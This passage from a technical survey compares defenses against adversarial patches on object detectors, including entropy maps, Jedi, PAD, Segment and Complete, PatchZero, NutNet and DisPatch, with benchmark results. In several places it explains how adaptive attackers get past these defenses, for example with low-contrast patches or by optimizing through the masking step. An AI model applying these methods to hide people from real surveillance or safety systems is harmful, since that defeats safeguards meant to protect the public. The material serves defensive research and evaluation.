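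The method uses traditional image processing instead of a neural network, so it needs little training data. On Pascal VOC, it raised the detector's mean AP (the average of AP over all classes) under attack from 31.3 to 53.8. On INRIA Person, a set of street and outdoor photographs of pedestrians, it raised the score from 19.0 to 40.3. These gains are large, but a detector with a score of 40 is still not reliable.

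Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) used edge detection for the same purpose, reasoning that high-entropy patches contain many edges and details. They reported an IoU of over 88% on patched images from two photograph collections.

### Jedi's heat map, completed mask and inpainting

High-entropy windows rarely cover a whole patch, because parts of it may have fairly low entropy. Jedi, a defense by Tarchoun and colleagues, therefore uses entropy only to find fragments of the patch, then reconstructs the rest of its shape.

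Jedi slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position as a heat map. It keeps the positions above a threshold:

$$\text{threshold} = \mu + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images from the same kind of setting. The first weight reflects how much risk the defender accepts, and the second adjusts the threshold to each image. Tarchoun and colleagues did not use a fixed threshold because outdoor scenes vary too much.

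Jedi then deletes small scattered fragments, since these usually come from ordinary edges. It passes the remaining map to an autoencoder, a small neural network that turns a few fragments into a filled-in shape. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons and learns from masks that show the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches. Finally, Jedi inpaints the masked area, working inward from the edge and replacing each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels from outside the mask. The result only has to stop the patch from working, so it doesn't need to match what was behind it.

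Jedi worked very well on CASIA, a collection of people walking in a controlled indoor setting. A patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues cut AP from 91.5 to 39.6, and Jedi brought it back to 88.2. Jedi's mask overlapped 93.5% of the patches with an IoU above 0.5. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy was 74.1% without an attack, 39.3% under attack and 64.3% under attack with Jedi.

Tarchoun and colleagues chose INRIA as an uncontrolled outdoor setting with high entropy. The attack cut AP there from 53.2 to 12.2, and Jedi restored it only to 28.0. Jedi located 38.8% of the patches, compared with 73.1% for gradient smoothing. The location test used natural-looking patches, which might partly explain Jedi's low rate, but the AP test used ordinary patches and the recovery was still poor. The abstract's claim that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average fits only the three easier collections.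 In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, gradient smoothing also did much better than Jedi on average across 11 detectors.

### False alarms in busy scenes

Ordinary background can make up much of what the defense marks, even when few ordinary windows score above the threshold. An image of 416 by 416 pixels, a common input size for detectors, contains 2,704 windows of 8 by 8 pixels. If 1% of ordinary windows score above the threshold, the defense marks about 27 windows that have nothing to do with an attack. A pedestrian whose box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall would carry a patch of about 45 by 45 pixels, which fills about 32 windows. Even if the defense marks all of those, almost half of the marked windows would be ordinary scenery.

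Deleting scattered fragments works if those 27 windows are spread over door frames and shoelaces, but a hedge, a net or a heap of rubble produces one large connected area, which looks much more like a patch. Jedi's autoencoder might make this worse, since it has learned to turn busy fragments into patch shapes. If a person stands in front of the hedge, the completed mask could cover part of them too.

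A busy background can also hide a patch. If the threshold rises because the whole image has high entropy, a patch that would be detected against a plain wall may fall below it. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the patch would also mark parts of the background, such as a hedge.

One way to reduce false alarms is to check whether the marked area affects the model's output. For their comparison with SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues turned Jedi into an alarm that, like Themis, goes off only if the output changes, here after Jedi inpaints the marked area. Inpainting a hedge would seldom change a classifier's label for a dog in the foreground, so the hedge usually wouldn't set off the alarm. However, the check requires running the protected model twice per image. An object detector's output also changes more easily than a single label, because one small box near the hedge might disappear.

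### PAD's search for a foreign object

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, assume that a patch has no meaningful connection with its surroundings, and that its image quality differs because it came from another source. PAD makes a heat map for each property to look for the patch. It needs no examples of patches or statistics from clean images.

For the connection with the surroundings, PAD uses mutual information, which measures how much one window's pixels reveal about another's. For neighboring windows A and B it is

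$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where p(a) and p(b) are the shares of pixels with shades a and b, and p(a,b) is how often the two shades occur together at the same position in both windows. Suppose the top half of A is dark and the bottom half light, as at a horizon, and B continues the same horizon. The pairs are then dark with dark half the time and light with light the other half, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If B is blank sky, it is 0. PAD averages the values for the windows above, below, left and right of each window. This takes far more computation than entropy, which makes PAD very slow.

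By this reasoning, a patch should have low mutual information with its surroundings. But PAD's formula uses the average directly as heat, so higher mutual information makes a window more suspicious. This probably works because the windows are small. If two windows of unrelated noise each have 64 pixels, all of different shades, then each pair of shades that occurs does so once, so p(a,b) is 1/64 and p(a)p(b) is 1/4,096. The logarithm of their ratio is 6, so the formula gives 6 bits, the maximum, even though the windows are unrelated. There are 65,536 possible pairs of shades, so even a fairly large window has too few pixels to estimate how often each occurs. In practice the score mostly rises with how busy the window is, much as entropy does. That weakens the argument that PAD handles complicated backgrounds because neighboring areas of a real scene are related.

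The other heat map comes from compression. JPEG splits an image into small blocks, converts each into amounts of coarse and fine detail, and divides every amount by a step size before rounding it. With a step of 10, an amount of 37 becomes 3.7, rounds to 4 and is decoded as 40. Compressing the image again in the same way leaves the 40 unchanged. If someone pastes in a patch that has never been compressed, its 37 becomes 40 while everything around it stays the same. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and maps the squared difference in pixel values that each one produces. An area changes least when the setting is close to the quality it already has, so a patch with a different compression history stands out.

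PAD rescales both maps to the same range, averages them, and keeps the top 20% of pixels in each image, even if the image contains no patch. It then removes isolated dots and fills small holes in the resulting mask. To get clean outlines, it runs the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that divides an image into regions without labeling them. PAD blacks out each region that is more than half covered by the mask. For example, it would black out a whole board that is 60% covered, but not the person holding it if only 10% of the person is covered.

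Jing and colleagues tested PAD on INRIA against existing attacks, none of which targeted PAD. These are the AP scores for a small version of the detector YOLOv5, which scored 95.7 on clean images. The noise square covers a corner of the picture, and the other patches are on the people and were made with the method of Thys and colleagues.

| Defense | Noise square, 100 by 100 pixels | Patch that lowers objectness | Patch that lowers objectness times class score |
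|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 28.5 | 45.2 |
| Gradient smoothing | 91.4 | 18.2 | 60.9 |
| Jedi | 90.7 | 43.0 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 93.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

All three defenses work against raw noise, but only PAD does well against both patches meant for printing. Gradient smoothing made one of those two patches more effective. On the same detector, PAD's scores for six natural-looking patches ranged from 42 to 79. For clean images, PAD changed AP by less than half a point on the three main detectors, because the hot areas in those images were usually scattered and the cleanup removed them.

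Much of PAD's advantage in these tests may come from the compression map. When Jing and colleagues ran each map alone on the detector YOLOv8n, compression scored 86.3 against the objectness patch, mutual information scored 78.6, and the two together scored 87.5. For four other patches, compression alone was within about three points of the full method, and slightly ahead on two of them. But software had pasted these patches into finished photographs. A camera compresses a printed patch together with the rest of the scene, so the patch has no separate compression history. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality may be weaker for printed patches, and that mutual information then works better.

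PAD still gets good results on printed patches. In APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches made for appearing attacks, PAD cut the attack success rate to 2.27%. Jing and colleagues also photographed people holding nine printed patches and kept 1,100 photographs in which the attacks tended to succeed. PAD did better than Jedi on these. But in later physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, several other defenses did better than PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches.

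### The smoother patch

An attacker who knows that a defense looks for busy areas can make a smoother patch. Gradient smoothing held up when Naseer and colleagues attacked it with a method that approximated the pixel updates by ignoring the defense's darkening step. The attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defense. But Zheng and colleagues got past the same defense by training smoother patches.

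The usual reply is that lowering a patch's entropy weakens it. Tarchoun and colleagues tested this by training a patch under an entropy limit. Entropy has no usable derivative, so they couldn't add it to the loss. Instead, they paused training at intervals and, if the patch was over the limit, changed all pixels of one color to the most similar color already in the patch. They tried this for several colors, kept the version that fooled the classifier most often, and repeated the process until the patch was under the limit. The resulting patches escaped Jedi more often, but the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 8%. Zheng and colleagues also concluded that lowering a patch's entropy makes it less effective.

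That experiment may overstate how much a patch weakens when it is made calmer. The patch had to make a classifier choose a wrong label, whereas a hiding patch only has to lower a detector's score. Merging colors one at a time is also a crude way to calm a patch. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* tests a more effective method on a detector, Faster R-CNN. To get past a defense that masks strong contrasts, the attackers limited every pixel value to a narrow band around mid-gray, 17% of the full range. An unrestricted patch cut the undefended detector's AP from 96.2 to 37.0. The low-contrast patch cut the defended detector's AP to 58.8, almost two thirds of that drop.

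A band that narrow holds about 43 shades, so the patch's entropy can't exceed about 5.4 bits. The patch's contrast was lower than that of the ordinary areas sampled from pedestrian photographs. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the patch would also flag much of the street scene.

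## Training a second model to recognize patches or unfamiliar regions

The low-contrast patch got past a defense that relied on one hand-picked measure. A defender can instead train a second neural network to find suspicious areas, so that it learns which features matter. Some researchers train this network on pictures of patches, but it may then miss a new patch. Others train it only on clean pictures and treat anything it handles badly as suspicious, so it may flag a harmless object that wasn't in those pictures.

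### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) uses a U-Net to locate patches. The U-Net takes a picture and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and the defense marks every pixel above 0.5. To train the U-Net, the researchers first attacked an object detector and collected 55,000 images with patches. Software had pasted in the patches, so the researchers knew the exact mask of each one. During training, they randomly swapped about 30% of these images for their clean versions.

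The segmenter is itself a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it further against patches aimed at the segmenter:

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}\big(S(A(x,P)),\, M\big)$$

S is the segmenter, A pastes the patch P onto the photograph x, M is the true mask, and 𝓛 measures how far the segmenter's output is from M. Training first changes the patch to make this error as large as possible, then changes the segmenter to reduce it, and repeats both steps with new photographs. Clean photographs get 30% of the weight so that the segmenter doesn't learn to mark everything as a patch.

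This second stage doesn't use the object detector, which saves a lot of computing. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the stage took about eight hours on ten graphics processors. Adversarial training of the detector took 32 hours for each of ten passes through the data. The same segmenter can also protect other detectors. A detector called SSD had a mean AP of 44.5 on clean images, and the defense kept it at 38.8 when each image had a patch of 100 by 100 pixels.

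### What the shape guarantee covers

A patch can still make the segmenter miss part of it. The second step assumes that the patch is a square with one of a few possible sizes, and looks for squares whose Hamming distance from the segmenter's raw mask (the number of pixels on which the two differ) is small enough.

Suppose a square has sides of s pixels. Let N be the number of marked pixels in the whole image and k the number of those inside the square. The square and the raw mask differ on s² − k unmarked pixels inside the square and N − k marked pixels outside it. As a share of the square's area, the distance d is

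$$\frac{d}{s^2} = 1 + \frac{N - 2k}{s^2}$$

The defense blacks out every square for which this share is at most a limit γ. If the raw mask is within γ of the true patch, the true patch is one of those squares, so the final mask covers all of it. Liu and colleagues start with γ at 0.10 and raise it in steps (0.37, 0.56, and so on, up to 0.99) until at least one square qualifies.

For example, suppose the segmenter marks the left 70 columns of a 100-by-100-pixel patch and 500 pixels of a hedge elsewhere. The raw mask is missing 3,000 pixels and has 500 too many, so the share is 0.35. No square qualifies at 0.10, but the true one does at 0.37. So does a square 30 pixels farther left, because it contains the same marked pixels. The raw mask doesn't show which side the missing strip is on, so the defense blacks out an area about 130 pixels wide. If the patch is on a person's chest, the extra 30-pixel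 strip may cover some of the person.

The guarantee depends on the segmenter doing reasonably well, and nothing limits how far an attacker can push the raw mask from the truth, so Segment and Complete is not a certified defense. The formula also works for only one main patch per image. Since γ stays below 1, a square can qualify only if it contains more than half of the marked pixels. If two patches of equal size are far apart and the segmenter marks both perfectly, neither square qualifies and the completion step returns nothing. For patches of unknown shape, Liu and colleagues also black out the raw mask, which would still remove both patches. They tested the defense with one patch per image.

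### Results on everyday, overhead and printed images

The table shows mean AP for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 test images from COCO and 1,000 from xView, a collection of overhead images. Each image had a 100-by-100-pixel patch, computed for that image and put in a random place. In the "patch" columns, the attacker ignored the defense.

| Defense | COCO, clean | COCO, patch | COCO, adaptive | xView, clean | xView, patch | xView, adaptive |
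|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| Adversarial training of the detector | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

Gradient smoothing lost almost all its benefit once the attacker took it into account, while Segment and Complete lost only about a point and did not lower the score on clean images. Most of Segment and Complete's robustness on COCO came from the second training stage, which trained the segmenter against its own attacker and raised the score under adaptive attack from 18.7 to 40.5. Shape completion raised it further to 44.0. On xView, shape completion made the larger contribution, raising the score from 15.4 to 22.1. However, Zheng and colleagues later found that their adaptive attack easily defeated Segment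 and Complete.

The test on printed patches was much smaller. Liu and colleagues drew the exact outline of every patch in APRICOT, the collection of photographed patches made for appearing attacks. They trained a larger segmenter on photographs of 54 of the patches and tested it on 138 photographs of the other six. The attack success rate fell from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (three photographs). An attack counted as a success only if the detector reported the object the attacker had chosen.

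Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, tested Segment and Complete with three detectors on APRICOT's other 873 photographs. The rate at which the detectors reported the attacker's chosen object fell from 8.2% to 3.0%. But the rate at which they reported any false object at the patch, which would still be a false alarm in a surveillance system, barely changed, from 42.4% to 41.1%.

### A "patch" class inside the detector

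Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, used the object detector itself to locate patches. With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, YOLOv2 outputs 25 numbers for each candidate box. Ad-YOLO, their modified YOLOv2, adds a 26th for the class "patch" and leaves the rest of the network's structure unchanged, so it takes hardly any extra time to run.

Ji and colleagues trained YOLOv2 to detect patches as well as people, using ordinary photographs and photographs of people carrying patches, with both objects labeled. YOLOv2 can report two overlapping objects, so a person holding a patch should produce one box labeled "person" and another labeled "patch". The defense does not mask the patch or fill it in, but the "patch" label also serves as an alarm.

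To make the training patches, they attacked YOLOv2, retrained it on the resulting patches, and repeated this on each retrained model until they had four models. They then ran five attacks on each model and saved ten versions of the patch during each, which gave 200 patches. They used 160 for training and held back 40.

A patch optimized against YOLOv2 lowered its AP for people from 88.1 to 33.9, while a patch optimized against Ad-YOLO lowered its AP from 86.9 to 80.3. The models retrained on patches without the extra patch class scored between 56 and 62 under the same kind of attack, so the extra class seems to help. On the held-back patches, pasted onto people who weren't in the training photographs, Ad-YOLO scored 77.8, compared with 79.7 on its training data.

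That small gap is weak evidence that Ad-YOLO can handle new patches. All 200 patches came from only 20 attack runs, all using the method of Thys and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues note that patches made against the same model look fairly similar. In the physical test, Ad-YOLO found people with printed patches in two scenes, but Ji and colleagues gave no success rates.

### PatchZero and the attacker who sees the mask

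Segment and Complete trains against an attacker who targets only the segmenter, while *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trains against one who also targets the protected model. PatchZero's locator is also a network that scores every pixel. The defense masks the pixels classified as adversarial, enlarges the mask by a few pixels and fills it with the average color of the training images.

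Attacking both models requires a derivative at every step, but the step that turns a score into a yes-or-no mask has no usable derivative. Xu and colleagues therefore use the real mask to calculate the output and replace it with a smooth curve to calculate the derivatives. Attackers often use this method on defenses with such a step.

The locator is trained in two stages because an untrained locator gives the attacker misleading gradients. In the first stage, the patches target only the protected model. Once the locator has begun to work, the patches target both models and are regenerated at every training step.

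PatchZero defended Faster R-CNN well on Pascal VOC against 120-by-120-pixel patches in random places. Mean AP at an overlap cutoff of 0.5 was 76.4 on clean images and 10.9 under attack, and PatchZero raised it to 66.1. A perfect mask would have given 68.8, so most of the remaining loss came from the patch covering objects. When the attacker targeted both models, mean AP with PatchZero was 60.0. The attacks limited how far each pixel could change from the original, so they were probably weaker than a printed patch could be.

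Even a very accurate mask can leave enough of a patch to do damage. In tests on RESISC-45, a scene-classification dataset of overhead images, the locator found 98.8% of the patch's pixels under adaptive attack. Each patch covered 9% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, so the locator missed only about 70 pixels, often at the patch's border. Yet the classifier's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 87.2% with a perfect mask. On clean images, the locator wrongly marked only about one pixel for every three images.

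The kind of patch used in training also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained versions of PatchZero on three attacks and tested each version on all three. One attack made fainter patches than the others. The version trained on that attack reached about 81% accuracy against the two stronger attacks, roughly as good as the versions trained on those attacks. Against the fainter patches, the version trained on them scored 77%, while the other two scored 72% and 67%. PatchZero also missed some patches whose texture resembled the background.

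### Patches missing from the training set

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well patch recognition carries over to new patterns. They pasted ten patterns made to fool image classifiers onto photographs from COCO and ImageNet. Each of their detectors extracts features from an image with a large pretrained network, then uses a simple classifier to label the whole image as clean or patched. The detectors don't produce a mask, so they could raise an alarm but not repair the image.

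Each detector was trained on clean images and images with one of the ten patterns. On new photographs with the same pattern, the best combination was right 99.3% of the time on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. On the nine patterns left out of training, the best results were 79.9% and 76.9%, from a different combination. The classifier that did best on the familiar pattern was among those that dropped the most, so its 99% score would have been a poor reason to choose it for detecting new attacks.

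Accuracy also depended on which pattern the detector was trained on. On COCO, its average accuracy on the other nine ranged from 73% to 86%. Random noise of the kind that cameras produce in poor light lowered accuracy by another five to six points on unfamiliar patterns, but by only two to three on familiar ones.

NAPGuard (Wu et al., 2024) is a separate detection model trained to draw boxes around patches. To provide a larger training set, Wu and colleagues built a collection of 9,266 images with 25 types of patches. They also added a training method called aggressive feature aligned learning to help the model recognize natural-looking patches.

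Zheng and colleagues then built a collection of 94,000 images containing 94 types of patches, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They used 60% of the images to retrain Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. They also tested two patterns from outside the collection, a cloak and a T-shirt designed to hide the wearer. The table gives AP for people before and after retraining.

| Pattern | Segment and Complete | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
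|---|---|---|---|
| Patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues (in the new collection) | 56.5 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 72.1 | 78.5 → 85.1 |
| T-shirt pattern (not in it) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |
| Cloak pattern (not in it) | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.29 → 22.36 | 52.2 → 73.2 |

Before retraining, Segment and Complete was almost useless against the cloak. After retraining on images that included no cloaks, it did nearly as well on the cloak as on a patch from its training set. The design of the defense hadn't changed, so the original failure came mostly from the segmenter's training data. Across the seven patterns Zheng and colleagues tested, the three defenses gained an average of 15.09 points. They gained about 10 points on the five patterns made with methods from the collection and about 29 on the two from outside it, where there was more room to improve.

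Ad-YOLO gained 29 points on the T-shirt but only four on the cloak. One possible reason is that Ad-YOLO leaves the pattern in the picture, so it has to find the person while the pattern is still affecting the network. Segment and Complete only has to recognize the patch, because it then fills the patch with black, which stops it from affecting the detector. But this doesn't explain Ad-YOLO's gain on the T-shirt, and two patterns are too few to settle the question.

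Nobody in this experiment attacked the retrained defenses, so the gains apply only to attackers who don't adapt. Lee and colleagues tested a new attack after adversarially training an object detector, without a separate patch finder, on photographs with 50 varied patches. The training cut the success rate of those patches from 62.1% to 16.2%, but the new attack on the hardened detector had a success rate of 58.8%, almost as high as before the training.

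### Learning only what clean images look like

A defender can avoid collecting patches by training a network only on clean images. NutNet (Lin et al., 2024) does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network relies on regularities in its training images, such as smooth walls and straight edges. It reconstructs images poorly when they lack those regularities.

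NutNet splits the image into blocks and passes each one through an autoencoder. It masks any block that differs greatly from its reconstruction, because a large difference is a sign that the block doesn't resemble clean images.

Zheng and colleagues found that the defense took only about 71 milliseconds per image and raised the average AP for people across 11 attacked detectors from 30.7 to 76.5. Ma and colleagues found a smaller improvement when they tested three detectors on INRIA Person under three kinds of hiding attack, with NutNet raising AP from 68.6 to 81.2. Segment and Complete reached only 70.1 in the same test, which again suggests that its original segmenter had learned too narrow a range of patches. The limit of the completion step may also have contributed, since these images often contain several people, each with a patch.

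NutNet also did well against appearing attacks. On APRICOT, it cut the rate at which a patch produced any false object from 42.4% to 25.0%, without needing examples of the patches.

An attacker can add the reconstruction error to the loss, but according to Ma and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that reducing this error conflicts with hiding the person. Even so, Zheng and colleagues found NutNet easier to bypass with an adaptive attack than defenses based on diffusion models, which are larger and partly random.

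### Repainting the picture with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. It learns to do this from clean pictures with added noise, so its output tends to resemble those pictures. DIFFender, which Kang and colleagues released in 2023, uses a diffusion model to locate the parts of an image that don't fit the distribution of clean ones. The model's randomness makes it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve a patch. But DIFFender is slow, taking about 12 seconds per image when Zheng and colleagues measured it. They also found an average AP for people of 56.2, well below NutNet's score.

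DisPatch, the defense by Ma and colleagues, uses a faster diffusion model that specializes in filling gaps. It repaints the whole picture and then decides which parts of the new version to keep:

1. **Repaint.** The defense resizes the image to 512 by 512 pixels and lays a grid of 32 by 32 squares over it, like a checkerboard. The diffusion model repaints all the black squares, using the white ones as context. Separately, it repaints the white squares from the black ones. Together the two results make a completely new picture.
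2. **Compare.** For every pixel, the defense measures how far its color has moved between the original and the new picture, then smooths these distances. A patch should change a lot, because the model is unlikely to invent the same pattern. A wall or a coat should change little.
3. **Replace.** A standard method called k-means sorts the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes. The defense replaces the second group with the repainted version and keeps the original pixels everywhere else.

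DisPatch uses a diffusion model to replace the patch with plausible content instead of a black fill, so mistakes should do less harm. In the same test on INRIA Person, Ma and colleagues found that DisPatch raised AP under attack from 68.6 to 89.3, compared with 87.2 for PAD. AP on clean images rose slightly, from 93.9 to 95.1. They suggest that repainting brings the photographs closer to the detectors' training data, since the detectors and the diffusion model were all trained on COCO.

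The size of the squares affects the result. With 16 squares to a side, a single square could cover a person's head or feet, and the model painted over them. With 64, each square had too little context around it, and the repainted picture showed a checkerboard pattern. In the test against the patch of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv3, AP was 88.8 with 16 squares to a side, 90.3 with 32 and 74.7 with 64.

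DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, using five noise-removal steps. With 50 steps it took 3.16 seconds and did no better. Even the faster version is too slow for a car, which travels about nine meters in 0.32 seconds at 100 kilometers per hour. Ma and colleagues propose using it on recorded video, where investigators can wait for the results.

They also printed a patch about 30 centimeters square, attached it to a person and took 600 frames from videos shot indoors, in sunlight and in shade. They counted the person as detected only if the detector's confidence was above 0.9, a strict standard. Without a defense, YOLOv3 missed the person in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the conditions. With DisPatch, it missed the person in 17% to 26% of frames, and with NutNet, 23% to 27%. For Faster R-CNN, DisPatch cut the rate from about 40% to 9% or less.

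Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, adding a loss term that rewarded the patch for looking the same after repainting. At the lowest weight they tried for this term, 0.5, the patch became much weaker, and the undefended detector's AP rose from 49.8 to 76.1. The defended detector's AP stayed above 90. The goals of fooling the detector and looking the same after repainting conflicted at almost every step of training.

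This is encouraging, but the attack was fairly simple. A patch succeeds if the final picture still hides the person, even if repainting changes the patch. An attacker could optimize for that directly, over many random repaintings. A weight below 0.5 might also have kept more of the patch's strength.

### When the unfamiliar thing is harmless

Defenses that learn from clean images mark anything that differs from those images, including harmless objects. Suppose a city's cameras use such a defense and a company introduces a small six-wheeled delivery vehicle that wasn't in any training picture. If the defense masks the vehicle, the detector receives a black area in its place and may report nothing, just as it would after a successful hiding attack.

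Whether NutNet masks parts of an unfamiliar vehicle probably depends more on the vehicle's surface than on its overall shape. NutNet checks one block of the image at a time, and a block of painted metal looks much the same on a new vehicle as on an old one. A new type of van with plain panels might well be left unmasked. A vehicle covered in netting, dense printed advertising or exposed machinery is more likely to contain blocks that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

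The last step of DisPatch can alter a picture that has no patch, because k-means always makes two groups. In an attacked picture, the patch might change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, fine detail by 0.1 and plain areas by 0.02. The patch then forms one group and everything else the other, so the detail stays as it was. In the same picture without a patch, the fine detail becomes the group with large changes, and the defense replaces it. This does no harm on a familiar street, because the model paints something similar. On the new delivery vehicle, it might replace an unusual sensor mast or cargo box with something typical of its training pictures.

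That might even help a detector that only has to report "vehicle", since the repainted version would look more ordinary. But it would be a problem for an analyst trying to identify the type of vehicle. Very small objects are at greater risk, because an object that fits inside one square of the grid leaves nothing in the neighboring squares for the model to work from.

The published measurements are reassuring only for familiar scenes. On INRIA Person, Ma and colleagues compared the clean parts of each picture before and after the defense. The average squared change, with pixel values from 0 to 1, was 0.0011 for NutNet, 0.0024 for DisPatch and 0.0066 for PAD. But COCO contains many pedestrians and street scenes, so little in these pictures was new to the diffusion model. Ma and colleagues also found photographs in APRICOT, which shows patches in many different settings, where NutNet masked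 harmless areas as well as the patch.

A locator trained on patches should have less trouble with the delivery vehicle, as long as nothing on it looks like a patch. A defense trained on clean images needs photographs of the vehicle added to its training set. This is easier than collecting new attacks, but it has to happen before the vehicle is on the street. To test for the problem directly, one could leave a familiar class, such as buses, out of the defense's training images and count how many buses the detector then misses in clean photographs.

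## After a region is flagged: erase it, fill it or call a person

Once the locator has marked a region, the defense can repair the image, raise an alarm or do both.

### What to put in place of the patch

The usual fill is black. If a black square replaces the board held by the woman in the street scene, the detector gets almost no signal from that area and has to recognize her from her head, arms and legs. Software often pads a detector's input images with a constant color, as Zheng and colleagues note, so the detector was probably trained on images with blank areas.

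The detector can still mistake the black square for an object. Ma and colleagues show three APRICOT photographs in which PAD found every patch and blacked it out, yet Faster R-CNN and SSD still reported objects where the black squares were. Over the whole collection, the rate of false objects at the patch was 33.8% with PAD, compared with 25.0% with NutNet, which uses gray, and 24.8% with DisPatch, which repaints the area. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, however, PAD reduced the AP of an appearing attack to zero on six detectors. That patch imitated a person, and the test counted only "person" boxes. A black square seldom looks like a person, so the test would miss most cases where the detector mistook the square for something else.

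Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the rough colors, which may not be enough because most attackers already train their patches to be smooth. Zheng and colleagues therefore dropped the darkening step of gradient smoothing and gave the method the same fill as the other defenses. This may partly explain why it averaged an AP of 71.6 in their benchmark, after doing so badly against printable patches in the PAD tests. They also turned Ad-YOLO's "patch" boxes into masks and filled them, although Ad-YOLO normally leaves the pattern in view. Since every patch Ad-YOLO found was filled, its poor result against the cloak probably means it didn't find the cloak.

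Inpainting extends the surrounding image into the hole, so the woman's coat covers the place where the board was. This needs an accurate mask. If a square patch is 45 pixels wide and the mask stops three pixels short of every edge, a ring of 504 patch pixels survives, about a quarter of the patch. Black fill leaves the ring unchanged, but a method that fills inward from the edge of the mask, like Jedi's, spreads the ring's colors into the hole.

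Zheng and colleagues tested nine defenses with black, gray and inpainted fills. Black did better than gray, and inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others, but the fill made little difference overall and mattered much less than the defense itself. Jing and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared black with Jedi's inpainting method inside PAD, using five detectors and nine patches. Black scored higher in 38 of the 45 combinations, by up to 12 points. Inpainting scored higher in the other seven, by about five points at most.

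The same group later found a case where the fill matters more. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense called SATED, which describes adversarial patches to a model that handles both images and text. That model looks for areas that don't belong in the scene and writes an instruction for removing them, and a generative model then repaints them. Across five patches, SATED's mean AP was between 77 and 90 with black fill and between 81 and 93 with the generative fill. The gain was more than 12 points on two of the patches. An older inpainting algorithm did worse than black fill on three of the five.

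These results are consistent if the fill matters only once the mask is good. In the localization tests, SATED's masks had an average IoU with the true patches of 77% to 90%, compared with 28% to 38% for PAD's. When the mask is poor, most of the damage comes from leftover patch or erased scenery, and a better fill can't do much about either. A better fill helps more when the mask is good, because the hole is then the main remaining problem.

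### Why the best mask didn't give the best detection

Zheng and colleagues measured how closely each defense's mask matched the true patch. NAPGuard, the model trained to draw boxes around patches, did far better than the others, and NutNet was only average. Yet NutNet had the lowest attack success rate and the highest average AP.

NutNet led narrowly in AP, with 76.5 against 76.1 for PAD and 75.9 for NAPGuard. NAPGuard beat NutNet on five of the 11 detectors, but NutNet was steadier, with a lowest score of 55.8 compared with 46.9 for NAPGuard. It is unclear why NAPGuard's much better masks gave it no advantage on average. Here are the figures for three patches, where overlap is the IoU between masks and true patches, pooled over all images.

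| Patch | AP, no defense | NAPGuard overlap | NAPGuard AP | NutNet overlap | NutNet AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 65.2 | 74.4 | 20.8 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA, designed to transfer between detectors | 36.6 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 18.1 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA, based on a clothing texture | 44.4 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 43.8 | 80.2 |

Against the patch of Thys and colleagues, NAPGuard's mask overlap was three times as high, but its AP was only two points higher. Against T-SEA, the better mask did lead to a higher AP. Against the clothing texture, NAPGuard's overlap was slightly better, but its AP was 12 points lower.

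IoU penalizes a missed patch pixel and a wrongly marked pixel equally, but the two errors don't affect the detector equally. For example, a patch of 45 by 45 pixels has 2,025 pixels. One mask covers 80% of the patch and nothing else, so its IoU is 0.80. Another covers the whole patch and also 8,100 pixels of the wall behind the person, so its IoU is 0.20. The first mask leaves 405 patch pixels in the picture, which may be enough to keep the person hidden. The second removes the whole patch, along with part of the wall, which isn't needed to detect the person.

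The pooled overlap also doesn't show how the errors are spread. A locator that outlines half of the patches perfectly and misses the other half can score about 50%, but it leaves half of the people without protection. A rough locator that finds most of every patch might score the same and protect nearly everyone. This could be what happened with the clothing texture, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

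Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses located larger patches more accurately but restored detection less well. A larger patch covers more of the person, and masking it cannot recover the part it covers.

### When the mask covers people

Erasing part of a wall does little harm, but a mask can also spread onto the person. PAD did poorly in physical tests by Zheng and colleagues because its masks often removed the people along with the patches. The tests used 540 frames of 30 types of printed patches, taken at distances of three to nine meters.

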